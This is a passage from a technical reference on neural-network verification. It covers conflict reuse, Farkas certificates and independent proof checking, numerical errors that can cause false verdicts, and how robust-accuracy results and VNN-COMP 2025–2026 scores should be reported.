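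Reusing the attack's result helped much more on the small networks. The new attack starts from the lowest-margin input that the previous attack found and changes only the newly freed pixels. Adding this to leaf reuse cut the mean time from 275 to 55 seconds on traffic signs and from 111 to 25 seconds on CIFAR-10.

#### Learned conflicts

Elsaleh and colleagues save conflicts, which are combinations of phases that the verifier has shown to contain no counterexample. At r = 1, the leaf where the second unit is active has a bound of 0.2, so "second unit active" is a conflict. It still holds at r = 0.9, so the verifier can skip that case without computing a bound. It no longer holds at r = 1.3, and using it there would make the verifier miss the counterexample x = 1.3.

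A conflict provably remains valid if the later query refines the earlier one, meaning that the network is the same, the set of allowed inputs is no larger, and no additional outputs count as violations. The earlier run need not have finished, because each conflict has its own proof.

During the search, a SAT solver (a program that checks whether a logical formula can be satisfied) compares the phases fixed so far with the saved conflicts. If the fixed phases include a complete conflict, the verifier drops the leaf. If they include all but one of a conflict's phases, the remaining unit must take the opposite phase to the one in the conflict. Like the cuts from BICCOS, saved conflicts can settle whether a counterexample exists but not the value of f*.

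In the search for a breaking radius, a query can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries at larger radii. Reusing conflicts under this restriction cut the mean time per image from 316 to 234 seconds.

The gain was larger when the earlier runs had timed out. In this test, Marabou first had five seconds for each query about a controller for docking spacecraft. If it timed out, the method halved the widest input range and tried each half with a time limit 1.5 times as long, passing on all the conflicts found. These stay valid because each half lies within the range that was split. Reusing the conflicts cut the mean time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times, and raised the number of queries solved from 489 to all 491. These figures leave out another 189 queries that Marabou solved without splitting, where there was nothing to reuse.

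Recording and checking conflicts also takes time, and reusing them may not save as much time as this takes. In the search for explanations of traffic-sign labels, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts that a later query could use. Even on those 70, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead for about the first 20 seconds, and the final explanations were only about 0.5% smaller with reuse. The saved conflicts may also contain phases that their proofs did not need, which makes them apply less often. Removing these phases would take further computation, and Elsaleh and colleagues leave this to future work.

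## Checking a claimed proof

A bound or a conflict saved from an earlier run is only as reliable as the program that computed it. A mature verifier is a large library, and Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible to prove such a program correct. It is easier to have the verifier record evidence for each verdict and to recheck that evidence with a separate, much simpler program. The evidence depends on the verdict:

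| Verdict | Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | an input | the input is allowed, and the network's margin there is negative |
| Proved | a list of leaves, with a certificate for each | the leaves cover every allowed input, and every certificate is valid |
| ε-optimal | an input with margin U, and a list of leaves with a certificate for each | the input is allowed, its margin is U, the leaves cover every allowed input, and the certificates prove f ≥ U − ε in each leaf |

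Checking a counterexample requires checking the input limits as well as the margin. At r = 1.25, the input x = 1.22 is a counterexample with a margin of −0.02. The input x = 1.3 has a lower margin of −0.1, but it is not a counterexample at this radius because it is outside the limits.

### A Farkas certificate for the worked example

At r = 1.1, splitting at x = 0.5 proves the property, with a bound of 0.2 in the left leaf and 0.1 in the right. To let a short program check this argument, we assume in each leaf that the margin is zero or negative, then add multiples of the inequalities to derive a contradiction. The multipliers form a Farkas certificate.

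In the leaf with x ≤ 0.5, the second unit is inactive, so y₂ = 0. We add three inequalities:

- 0.2 + y₁ − 2y₂ ≤ 0, the assumed violation, multiplied by 1;
- −y₁ ≤ 0, multiplied by 1;
- y₂ ≤ 0, multiplied by 2.

Both variables cancel, which leaves 0.2 ≤ 0. This is false, so the leaf contains no violation.

In the leaf with x ≥ 0.5, the second unit is active, so y₂ = x − 0.5. The next table shows each inequality after multiplication, with the constants moved to the right-hand side:

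| Inequality | Multiplier | x | y₁ | y₂ | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ − 2y₂ ≤ −0.2 (assumed violation) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| x − y₁ ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ − x ≤ −0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| x ≤ 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Sum | | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The sum is 0 ≤ −0.1, which is again false. At r = 1.3, the same multipliers would give 0 ≤ 0.1, which is true, so there would be no contradiction and a checker would reject the certificate.

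We write the inequalities of a leaf as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables. A Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers y with y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. If some v satisfied all the inequalities, then 0 = yᵀAv ≤ yᵀb < 0, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory system of finitely many linear inequalities has such a certificate, so any leaf that a linear program can show to be contradictory has a proof in this format.

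*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a checker that tests only these three conditions, using exact arithmetic on fractions. (PWL stands for piecewise linear.) The paper also shows that a certificate for d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The table has three variables and four multipliers, so it reaches this limit.

To prove the value of f* rather than just its sign, we change the assumption from f ≤ 0 to f ≤ U − ε. At r = 1.1, the input x = 1.1 gives U = 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the assumption becomes f ≤ 0.09, and the same multipliers give 0 ≤ −0.11 in the left leaf and 0 ≤ −0.01 in the right. Both inequalities are false, so f* lies between 0.09 and 0.1.

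### Checking that no case is missing

A proof can be wrong even if every certificate in it is valid, because a leaf may be missing, like the one lost at a timeout in the search for explanations. The checker therefore has to follow the tree from the root and confirm that every split has a child for each phase of the same unit and that every path ends in a leaf with a certificate.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, formally requires the children to cover the parent without overlapping. Only coverage is necessary for a proof. For example, the leaves x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5 overlap at x = 0.5, but proving the property twice at that input doesn't invalidate the proof.

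The inequalities must also describe the right problem. If a proof file contained x ≤ 1.1 for a query with r = 1.3, both certificates would be valid but would apply to a different problem. The checker should therefore build the inequalities itself from the network and the specification. It must use the stored weights, since rounding them to six digits in the file gives a different network.

### Multipliers that do not quite cancel

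Solvers compute multipliers in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits, so the variables may not cancel exactly. Suppose the solver returns 0.999 as the last multiplier in the table. The sum is then −0.001x ≤ −0.1011, so the test yᵀA = 0 fails and a strict checker rejects the certificate.

The proof is easy to fix, because x is at most 1.1. The left-hand side is therefore at least −0.0011, which is greater than −0.1011, so the inequality is still false.

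Marabou's proofs have this correction built in. Marabou writes the linear part of a problem as equations with zero on the right-hand side, plus a range for every variable. A certificate gives one multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives a weighted sum of the variables that must be zero if all the equations hold. It then computes the largest value this sum can take over the variables' ranges. If that value is negative, the equations cannot all hold within those ranges. The multipliers can be any numbers, so an inaccurate one may make the proof fail but cannot make a false proof pass.

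### Proofs from Marabou

A Marabou proof is a tree of splits in which each leaf has one such list of multipliers, called a proof vector. The proof also contains lemmas, which record tighter ranges that Marabou derived from the ReLUs. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, even if the input's known upper bound was 7. Linear equations alone do not imply this, so each lemma needs a proof vector for the bound it starts from and a named rule for the step through the ReLU.

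The original checker for these proofs was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make some of the same errors as the verifier. As Komendantskaya recounts, Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that lets users both run a program and prove it correct. The new checker uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic and was the first formally verified proof checker for neural networks. But it does not yet check the proofs of lemmas, which limits it to small networks.

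Lemmas make up much of a proof, and many of them are unnecessary. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove them in two steps:

1. Start from the proof vector of a leaf and find the ranges it relies on. Keep only the lemmas that supplied them, then do the same for the proof vectors of those lemmas.
2. Use the slack in each contradiction. In the table above, the sum is −0.1, although any negative number would do. Suppose the bound x ≤ 1.1 came from a lemma that had tightened x ≤ 1.15. Without the lemma the sum would be −0.05, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can go.

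The published pseudocode for the second step removes a lemma even if that reduces the slack to exactly zero. In a leaf, the sum would then be zero, which is not a contradiction. A checker would reject the result, so the error could spoil a valid proof but not cause a false one to be accepted.

These are the mean results for queries that all the tested versions of Marabou solved, with the minimisation that removes the lemmas that contribute least:

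| Benchmark | Proof vectors before | After | Checking time before | After | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| CORA (digits) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +5.4% |
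| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |

The largest reduction in proof size is a little under sixfold, although the paper's conclusion mentions an order of magnitude. On the digit benchmark, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it. Checking time falls by more than proof size on most benchmarks, perhaps because the remaining vectors have fewer non-zero entries.

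Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. On ACAS Xu, 57 of 180 queries ran out of memory when Marabou kept every lemma. With the first step alone, none ran out of memory, and the number of proved properties rose from 82 to 107.

### An independent checker

Only programs written for Marabou can read Marabou's own proof format. PICID, a verifier built on Marabou, instead writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers. Carcara, an existing program with no special support for neural networks, can check these proofs with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID and checks only simple steps.

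PICID leaves the case distinctions to a SAT solver that records its own proof. In the worked example, the certificate for one leaf would rule out that the second unit is inactive, and the certificate for the other would rule out that it is active. The SAT solver's part of the proof derives a contradiction from these two statements, so Carcara would detect a missing case.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, had Carcara check the proofs from four benchmarks. With PICID running on 16 cores, the results were:

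| Benchmark | Reported as proved | Proof valid | Proof with holes | Proof invalid | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CERSYVE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Fully connected digit classifiers | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 598 | 527 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 54 |

Before PICID writes a proof vector, it tests whether the vector gives a contradiction. If rounding has prevented this, PICID leaves the step unproved and marks it as a hole for another solver to settle. The proof is incomplete until every hole is settled.

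According to the paper, more than 99% of the proofs were valid. This counts only the 532 checks that finished, of which 527 succeeded. Of all 598 properties that PICID reported as proved, 88% had a fully checked proof.

The exceptions show why checking is worthwhile. On CERSYVE, four of the ten claimed proofs had a hole or an invalid step. PICID's verdict was wrong for one of these four properties, which has a counterexample. The holes in that proof marked the parts of the search where the error could have occurred.

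The 54 missing proofs are for properties that PICID settled during preprocessing, before the search began. PICID's proofs do not cover preprocessing, which also translates the network and the property into equations. An error in the translation would therefore pass Carcara's check, like the wrong radius in the earlier example.

Checking can also take longer than verifying. On ACAS Xu, Carcara took a mean of 1,014 seconds to check a proof and PICID took 618 seconds to produce one, though Carcara used one thread and PICID used 16 cores. Without parallel solving, PICID proved 95 properties instead of 110, but the mean checking time on the queries that every method solved was 114 seconds, compared with 288 seconds with parallel solving. The parallel workers do not share what they learn, so the combined proof probably repeats many derivations.

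### Verifiers that produce no proofs

Few verifiers produce proofs. Isac and colleagues name only Marabou and NeuralSAT as earlier proof-producing tools for ReLU networks; their list omits α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and nnenum. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT proved 135 properties in a mean of 76 seconds. PICID proved 110 and took eight times as long on average, but 98 of its proofs passed their check, compared with 58 of NeuralSAT's. NeuralSAT's checker also repeatedly calls a MILP solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a successful check still depends on a large numerical program.

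The fastest verifiers are the hardest to equip with proofs because they rely on bound propagation. In principle, the slopes and the multipliers β for a leaf contain the certificate, and a small program could recompute the bound from them exactly. But every unit's range also needs a proof, because the lines for the unit depend on that range. PICID avoids this difficulty by not using bound propagation, which is one reason it is slower.

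Proofs for simplified networks raise a similar problem. Some verifiers replace a group of units with the range of their combined contribution, which gives a smaller network that is faster to verify. In the worked example at r = 0.55, we could replace the first unit's output with its range, 0 to 0.55. The second unit outputs at most 0.05, so the margin is at least 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.1. At r = 1.1 the same simplification gives a lower bound of only −1, so the verifier would have to restore the first unit.

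*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes two proofs for a result obtained by simplifying the network. One shows that the property holds for the simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network allows every output of the original. The checker needs both networks for the second proof, but it can recompute the replacement ranges with interval arithmetic and does not have to search for a good simplification.

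The authors describe this as work in progress and have not yet implemented or tested it, so the expected savings in proof size are a conjecture. Their example shows why the second proof is necessary. The merged units contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, but the constraints printed for Marabou use −0.05 to 0.45, which is the range of the network's output. A checker that recomputed the interval would catch this error.

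Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct, so that individual runs need no proof. Isac and colleagues describe two examples. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover, published in 2026, is formally verified but can handle only networks with a few neurons. The other program, also formally verified, proves robustness by bounding how fast a network's outputs can change. It checks only robustness, and may fail to prove it even when the network is robust.

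### Which solver errors can create a false proof

If a verifier writes no proof, the user has to judge whether numerical errors could have changed the verdict. Some errors only make a property harder to prove, while others can make a violated property appear proved.

MILP solvers accept small deviations from their constraints. By default, Gurobi accepts a value for a binary variable if it is within 0.00001 of 0 or 1. Suppose the encoding uses limits of −1,000 and 1,000 for a unit's input. If the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, the constraint y ≤ 1,000a lets an inactive unit output up to 0.01 when it should output 0. The solver then minimises over a larger set, which can only lower the minimum, so the lower bound gets weaker but remains valid.

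The same tolerance can produce a false counterexample. At r = 1.19, the second unit is active at x = 1.19 and outputs 0.69. If the solver accepts a = 0.99999 as 1, the constraint y ≤ t + 1,000(1 − a) lets the output rise to 0.70. The margin then appears to be −0.01, but running the network at x = 1.19 shows that it is 0.01. If the limits were the unit's actual range, −1.69 to 0.69, the extra output would be at most 0.000017, so tight ranges improve accuracy as well as speed.

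| Error | Effect | Possible wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An almost whole binary variable counts as whole | the solver searches too large a set | violated |
| An input slightly outside its limits counts as allowed | the solver searches too large a set | violated |
| A dual bound ignores terms that did not quite cancel | the bound may be too high | proved |
| Rounding makes a negative bound positive | the search discards a leaf that may contain a counterexample | proved |
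| Rounding makes a hidden unit's range too narrow | the relaxation excludes real values | proved |

The multiplier of 0.999 can lead to a wrong dual bound. Let r = 1.201, so that the property fails and f* is −0.001. In the leaf with x ≥ 0.5, f = 1.2 − x. Applying the multiplier to the constraint x ≤ 1.201 gives f ≥ 0.000201 − 0.001x. A solver that treats the −0.001x term as zero reports a positive lower bound even though the property is violated.

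An error of 0.001 is much larger than one would expect from a good solver, but large weights and wide ranges multiply smaller errors in the same way.

A simple precaution is to discard a leaf only if its bound exceeds a small positive threshold, such as 0.0001. This prevents false proofs as long as the total error in the bound is smaller than the threshold, which the user has to establish separately. However, properties with a true minimum below the threshold remain unproved.

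### Safe dual bounds and exact solvers

To get a safe dual bound, we take each term that did not cancel and add its lowest possible value over the variable's range to the bound. In the example, −0.001x can be as low as −0.001201, so the bound becomes 0.000201 − 0.001201 = −0.001, which is valid and here equals f*.

The computer must also round every step of this calculation downwards, because otherwise the correction could contain a new error. The extra work is small, about one pass through the constraints. Every variable needs a finite range, which verifiers compute anyway. But wide ranges make the correction large, so a bound that was barely positive may become negative.

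A MILP solver needs this protection at every leaf of its tree. SCIP, an open-source solver, has an exact mode that provides it. This mode uses floating-point arithmetic with safe bounds where possible and switches to exact fractions where those bounds are not enough. Exact fractions suit neural networks because every floating-point weight is exactly equal to a fraction. The stored version of 0.1, for example, is a fraction slightly larger than one tenth.

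SCIP can also write a proof in VIPR, a certificate format for MILPs. A VIPR file is a list of inequalities, each with the reason it follows from earlier ones. At r = 1.1, such a file could contain derivations of f ≥ 0.2 under the assumption a₂ = 0 and of f ≥ 0.1 under a₂ = 1. Since a₂ must be 0 or 1, a further line would give f ≥ 0.1 without either assumption. A checker can verify each line in turn without repeating the search.

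Exact solving is slower than ordinary solving, and its fractions can grow very long. It is most practical for small networks, or for rechecking a few leaves whose bounds are close to zero. A safe bound is usually enough for the other leaves.

### From the exact network to the deployed one

Even a correct proof in exact arithmetic applies only to an idealised network that never rounds. The deployed program rounds after almost every operation, so its margin can differ slightly from f(x). In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) treat this as one of several gaps between the network that researchers verify and the one that people use.

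Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that, because of this gap, deployed networks can violate robustness claims that a verifier has proved. Szász and colleagues found in 2025 that this can still happen with current verifiers.

Rounding depends on the order of operations, which can differ between machines. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each addition rounds back down. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. So a proof about one machine's rounding may not hold on another.

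One remedy is to prove that the exact margin is larger than the rounding error. Let η be an upper bound on the difference between the deployed and exact margins, in either direction, over all allowed inputs. If the exact margin is always greater than η, the deployed margin is always positive. Suppose η is 0.002 in the worked example. At r = 1.19, the exact minimum is 0.01, so the deployed margin is at least 0.008. At r = 1.199, the exact minimum is only 0.001, so this argument doesn't show that the deployed margin is positive. The largest radius we can certify falls from just under 1.2 to just under 1.198.

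Finding η requires bounding the rounding error in every layer. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a weighted sum of 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 50, the total error is at most about 1,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 50 = 0.003, regardless of the order in which the terms are added. Later layers can enlarge this error, so for deep networks the proved η may be far larger than any difference that actually occurs. The calculation must also use the precision of the actual hardware, since some processors round more coarsely to run faster.

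The alternative is to verify the program itself, with the rounding and the order of operations included in the problem. This avoids the loss of radius, but the proof applies only to that program on that kind of machine. The linear methods in this reference also don't apply directly, because a rounded sum is not a linear function of its inputs. Isac and colleagues acknowledge in their work on smaller proofs that modelling particular implementations is still an open challenge for verifiers.

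Besides rounding, the file format can cause differences. Most verifiers read networks from files in the ONNX format, so they verify a translation of the trained network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution, for example, in a single sentence without a formula. Two programs can therefore read the same file and compute different functions. A working group has begun to define a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

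Until then, a user can at least run the translated network and the deployed program on the same inputs and compare their margins. This may reveal a faulty translation, but testing a sample of inputs cannot prove that the difference stays below η everywhere. Counterexamples are easier to transfer, because if the deployed program gives an input a negative margin, the violation is real for that program, whatever arithmetic the verifier used to find it.

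## Reporting results when some runs did not finish

Each run checks one input, but most published claims are about a whole test set. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly under every allowed change. An input that the network misclassifies without any change counts as not robust, because the unchanged input is also allowed.

Suppose a verifier proves the property for 900 of 1,000 inputs, finds counterexamples for 60 and leaves 40 unknown. Robust accuracy is then between 90.0%, if none of the 40 is robust, and 94.0%, if all of them are. The width of this interval is the share of inputs left unknown. An attack without proofs gives only the upper bound.

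Dropping the unknowns gives 900/960 = 93.75%, which lies inside the interval but is neither a lower nor an upper bound. It would be correct only if the unfinished inputs were robust as often as the finished ones, which is doubtful because the unfinished inputs are harder.

Dropping unknowns also raises a verifier's score when it misses counterexamples. If a weaker attack found only 10 of the 60 counterexamples, and the other 50 runs ended as unknown, the interval would widen to 90.0–99.0% but still be correct. The accuracy calculated without unknowns would rise to 900/910 = 98.9%, although we know from the first set of runs that robust accuracy is at most 94.0%.

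Intervals also limit comparisons between two networks. If one has a robust accuracy between 90% and 94% and the other between 92% and 93%, the first may be up to 3 percentage points worse or up to 2 points better.

The interval of 90.0–94.0% covers only the test set. If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample of those the network will receive in use, an estimate for all such inputs also has sampling error. Allowing for this at the usual 95% level widens the interval to about 88.1–95.5%. Longer runs can reduce the number of unknowns but not the sampling error, which shrinks only with a larger sample.

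### Error intervals from 2017

Tjeng and colleagues published intervals of this kind for the error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. Their MILP solver had 1,200 seconds per image. These are the results for digit classifiers at a radius of 0.1:

| Training and type of network | Error found by PGD | Error interval | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation, small convolutional | 4.11% | exactly 4.38% | 0 |
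| Linear relaxation, large convolutional | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 1 |
| PGD, small convolutional | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 300 |
| PGD, fully connected | 9.03% | exactly 9.74% | 0 |
| Semidefinite relaxation, fully connected | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 1,645 |

The last column assumes the standard test set of 10,000 images. This is consistent with the paper, which gives the share of timeouts for the last classifier as 0.1645, equal to the width of its interval.

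The two small convolutional networks can't be ranked. The first has an error of 4.38%, which lies inside the other's interval of 4.21–7.21%.

For the last classifier, a verifier by Raghunathan and colleagues had certified 372 of the images on which the MILP solver timed out. Adding these proofs reduces the unknowns from 1,645 to 1,273 and the upper end of the interval from 30.81% to 27.09%. The lower end stays at 14.36% because the proofs add no counterexamples.

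This improvement required the verdicts on individual images, not just the published intervals. On its own, the other verifier gave an upper bound of 34.77%, which is worse than 30.81%, but combining the two helps because each verified images that the other did not.

Tjeng and colleagues also made this classifier sparser by setting its smallest weights to zero. In each sparse version they removed a quarter of the second layer's weights and a larger share of the first layer's:

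| First-layer weights removed | Error interval |
|---|---|
| none | 14.36–30.81% |
| 50% | 14.60–25.25% |
| 80% | 15.03–18.26% |
| 90% | 17.97–18.76% |

The interval for the 80% version lies entirely inside the original network's interval, so the original may be the more robust of the two. A paper that reported only the upper ends could still present the 80% version as a large gain in robustness.

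### What a timeout count depends on

A count of timeouts describes the verifier, its settings, the machine and the time limit as well as the network. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on the first classifier in the 2017 table with three MILP solvers:

| MILP solver | Error interval | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | exactly 4.38% | 3.52 s |
| Cbc | 4.30–4.82% | 18.92 s |
| GLPK | 3.50–7.30% | 35.78 s |

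With GLPK, this complete verifier did worse than two incomplete methods combined, PGD and an earlier fast verifier, which had already given 4.11–5.82%. All these intervals contain 4.38%, as they should. If two intervals for the same network, test set and radius do not overlap, at least one of them is wrong.

A time limit can also cover only part of a run. Here the 1,200-second limit applied to solving the final MILP but not to computing the ranges, so only 3% of the runs with symmetric limits counted as timeouts, although computing the ranges alone took over an hour on average.

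Mean times are hard to interpret if a paper does not state how unfinished runs were counted. With GLPK, 3.80% of the images had no verdict. If each of these runs had lasted until the 1,200-second limit, together they would have added 45.6 seconds to the mean, more than the whole reported mean of 35.78 seconds. Either the mean leaves out some of these runs or they ended before the limit.

Leaving out unfinished runs can make the better tool look slower. Suppose tool A solves 90 of 100 instances in 10 seconds each. Tool B solves the same 90 equally fast and the other ten in 300 seconds each. The mean over solved instances is 10 seconds for A and 39 for B. Counting each timeout as the full 600-second limit raises A's mean to 69 seconds, but doubling the limit would raise it to 129 without any change in the tool. A plot of how many instances each tool has solved after any given time avoids both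 problems.

### Rules and results of VNN-COMP 2025

VNN-COMP runs all tools under common rules. Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools competed in 2025 on 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and on nine more in an extended track. A correct verdict scored 10 points, a wrong one −150 and an "unknown" 0, with no bonus for speed. Guessing therefore raised the expected score only if the guess was right more than 15 times in 16.

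The time limits for all the instances in a benchmark could total at most six hours, so benchmarks with many instances had short limits. The limit was 20 seconds per instance in SafeNLP, which has 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers, and 116 seconds in ACAS Xu, which has 186 instances. Teams could choose among three equally priced cloud machines, one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and two with a GPU and fewer processors. The tools took between 0.9 and 14.2 seconds to start, and the organisers adjusted the limits for this.

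On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others a proportional score. The totals for the regular track, with a maximum of 1,600, were:

| Tool | Score, strict check | Score, tolerant check | Solved, strict check | Wrong, strict check | Wrong, tolerant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
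| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

Under the strict check, NNV ranks above nnenum although it solved 495 fewer instances. NNV entered 15 benchmarks and nnenum entered 11. Every benchmark has equal weight, so the 12 instances of CERSYVE count as much as the 1,080 of safeNLP.

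The share of instances proved in a benchmark does not measure robust accuracy. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove robust, so α,β-CROWN's 100 proofs on 200 instances give little information about how robust the networks are on ordinary images.

### When two tools disagree

The organisers settle a disagreement by running the network on the claimed counterexample. In 2025 they found that the same input could give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so some counterexamples did not violate the property on their machine. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of scores. The strict check counts a counterexample only if the recomputed output violates the property, and the tolerant check allows an error of up to 10⁻⁶.

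The choice of check made a large difference on safeNLP. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds rule out a violation. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Under the strict check, SobolBox had 795 correct proofs and 21 wrong verdicts, and scored 6,950 points. Under the tolerant check, the same answers counted as 413 correct proofs and 403 wrong verdicts, and scored −54,170 points.

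The strict scores cannot all be right. They include 795 proofs by SobolBox and 647 counterexamples by α,β-CROWN, a total of 1,442 on a benchmark of 1,080 instances. At least 362 instances must therefore have received points for both a proof and a counterexample.

SoundnessBench shows the same problem on instances with known answers. Every instance has a counterexample built into it, so any claimed proof is probably due to a bug in the verifier. Under the strict check, NeuralSAT still earned points for 12 proofs and CORA for 18, while the tolerant check counted all 30 as wrong.

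On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 proofs and won the benchmark under the strict check. Under the tolerant check, 19 of these proofs were wrong and its score fell to zero. No tool refuted the other 171, but they could still be wrong, and NNV has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The number of wrong verdicts found in a competition is a lower bound on the number of errors, because an error goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance.

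### The 2026 edition

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a new rule for counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly within its limits. The organisers recompute the output with fixed versions of the software. If that output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample does not refute another tool's proof.

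In the worked example at r = 1.19995, f* is 0.00005 and the property holds. A tool that returned x = 1.19995 as a counterexample and a tool that proved the property would still both get full points, but the rule now marks such opposite verdicts separately, so a reader can exclude them. An input of 1.2001 would not count as a counterexample, although its margin is negative, because it is outside the limits.

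The organisers presented the competition's results in Lisbon in July 2026. Thirteen tools from 11 teams took part. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was a new tool that its developers had built in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT ran on the machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so its results in the two years come from different hardware as well as different software.

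Another newcomer, SuperSimple, only runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if they do not settle the property. It came ninth, ahead of nnenum, which can search until it reaches a verdict but entered only half of the regular benchmarks. SuperSimple is mainly useful as a baseline. If it solves nearly all the instances in a benchmark, another tool's high score there is weak evidence that the tool's search is good.

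Ladner and colleagues repeat the six-hour rule, but their table lists total limits of 15 hours for one benchmark and 11.5 hours for another. The limits of the individual instances are therefore a better basis for comparing timeouts than the general rule.

### Comparing bounds as well as solved instances

A solved count does not distinguish between unfinished runs. Suppose two verifiers time out on the worked example at r = 1, the first with a lower bound of −0.1 and the second with −0.28. Neither run adds to its verifier's solved count, but the first is much closer to a proof and proves more of the weaker requirements a user might have.

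Averaging lower bounds over different networks is misleading, because a network with larger scores has larger margins. A better measure is the percentage of the initial gap that each verifier has closed. If both start from the triangle relaxation's bound of −0.3, and the best known upper bound is 0.2, the initial gap is 0.5. The first verifier has closed 0.2 of it, or 40%, and the second 0.02, or 4%. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change these percentages. They are comparable only if all verifiers share the same starting bound and upper bound.

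This comparison is fair only on instances that none of the tools has solved. A verifier that stops at the first positive lower bound may stop at 0.001, while another reaches 0.1 in its last step, but both bounds prove the property equally well. Recording the bounds at fixed times, such as after 10, 60 and 600 seconds, makes the comparison depend less on the final time limit.

Better bounds do not always lead to more verdicts. A tool can close 90% of the gap on every instance without deciding any of them, so reports still need to include the number of instances solved.

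### What a report must state

For the test set at the start of this section, a short summary could read: "On 1,000 randomly chosen test images, the verifier proved 900 robust, found counterexamples for 60 and ran out of time on 40, with 600 seconds per image on one GPU. Robust accuracy on these images is between 90.0% and 94.0%." To judge such a claim, a reader also needs the following:

1. The exact network file, the allowed set (radius, distance measure and valid input range) and the treatment of ties.
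2. How the authors chose the inputs, and whether they removed misclassified, easy or already broken ones.
3. Separate counts of proofs, counterexamples, timeouts, crashes, unsupported networks and runs that a predictor stopped. With any misclassified inputs, these must add up to the size of the test set.
4. The time limit, what it covers (start-up, attack, ranges, search), and how unfinished runs enter any mean time.
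5. The processor, GPU and memory, the number of parallel runs, the versions of the verifier and its solver, all settings and random seeds, and whether anyone tuned the settings on the test instances.
6. Whether "proved" means a sound proof, a probabilistic guarantee or the failure of a search, together with the numerical tolerances and the results of any independent proof check.
7. The counterexamples themselves, with the software that recomputed their margins and the tolerance it allowed.
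8. The verdict, both final bounds and the running time for every instance, in a file that others can combine with their own results.
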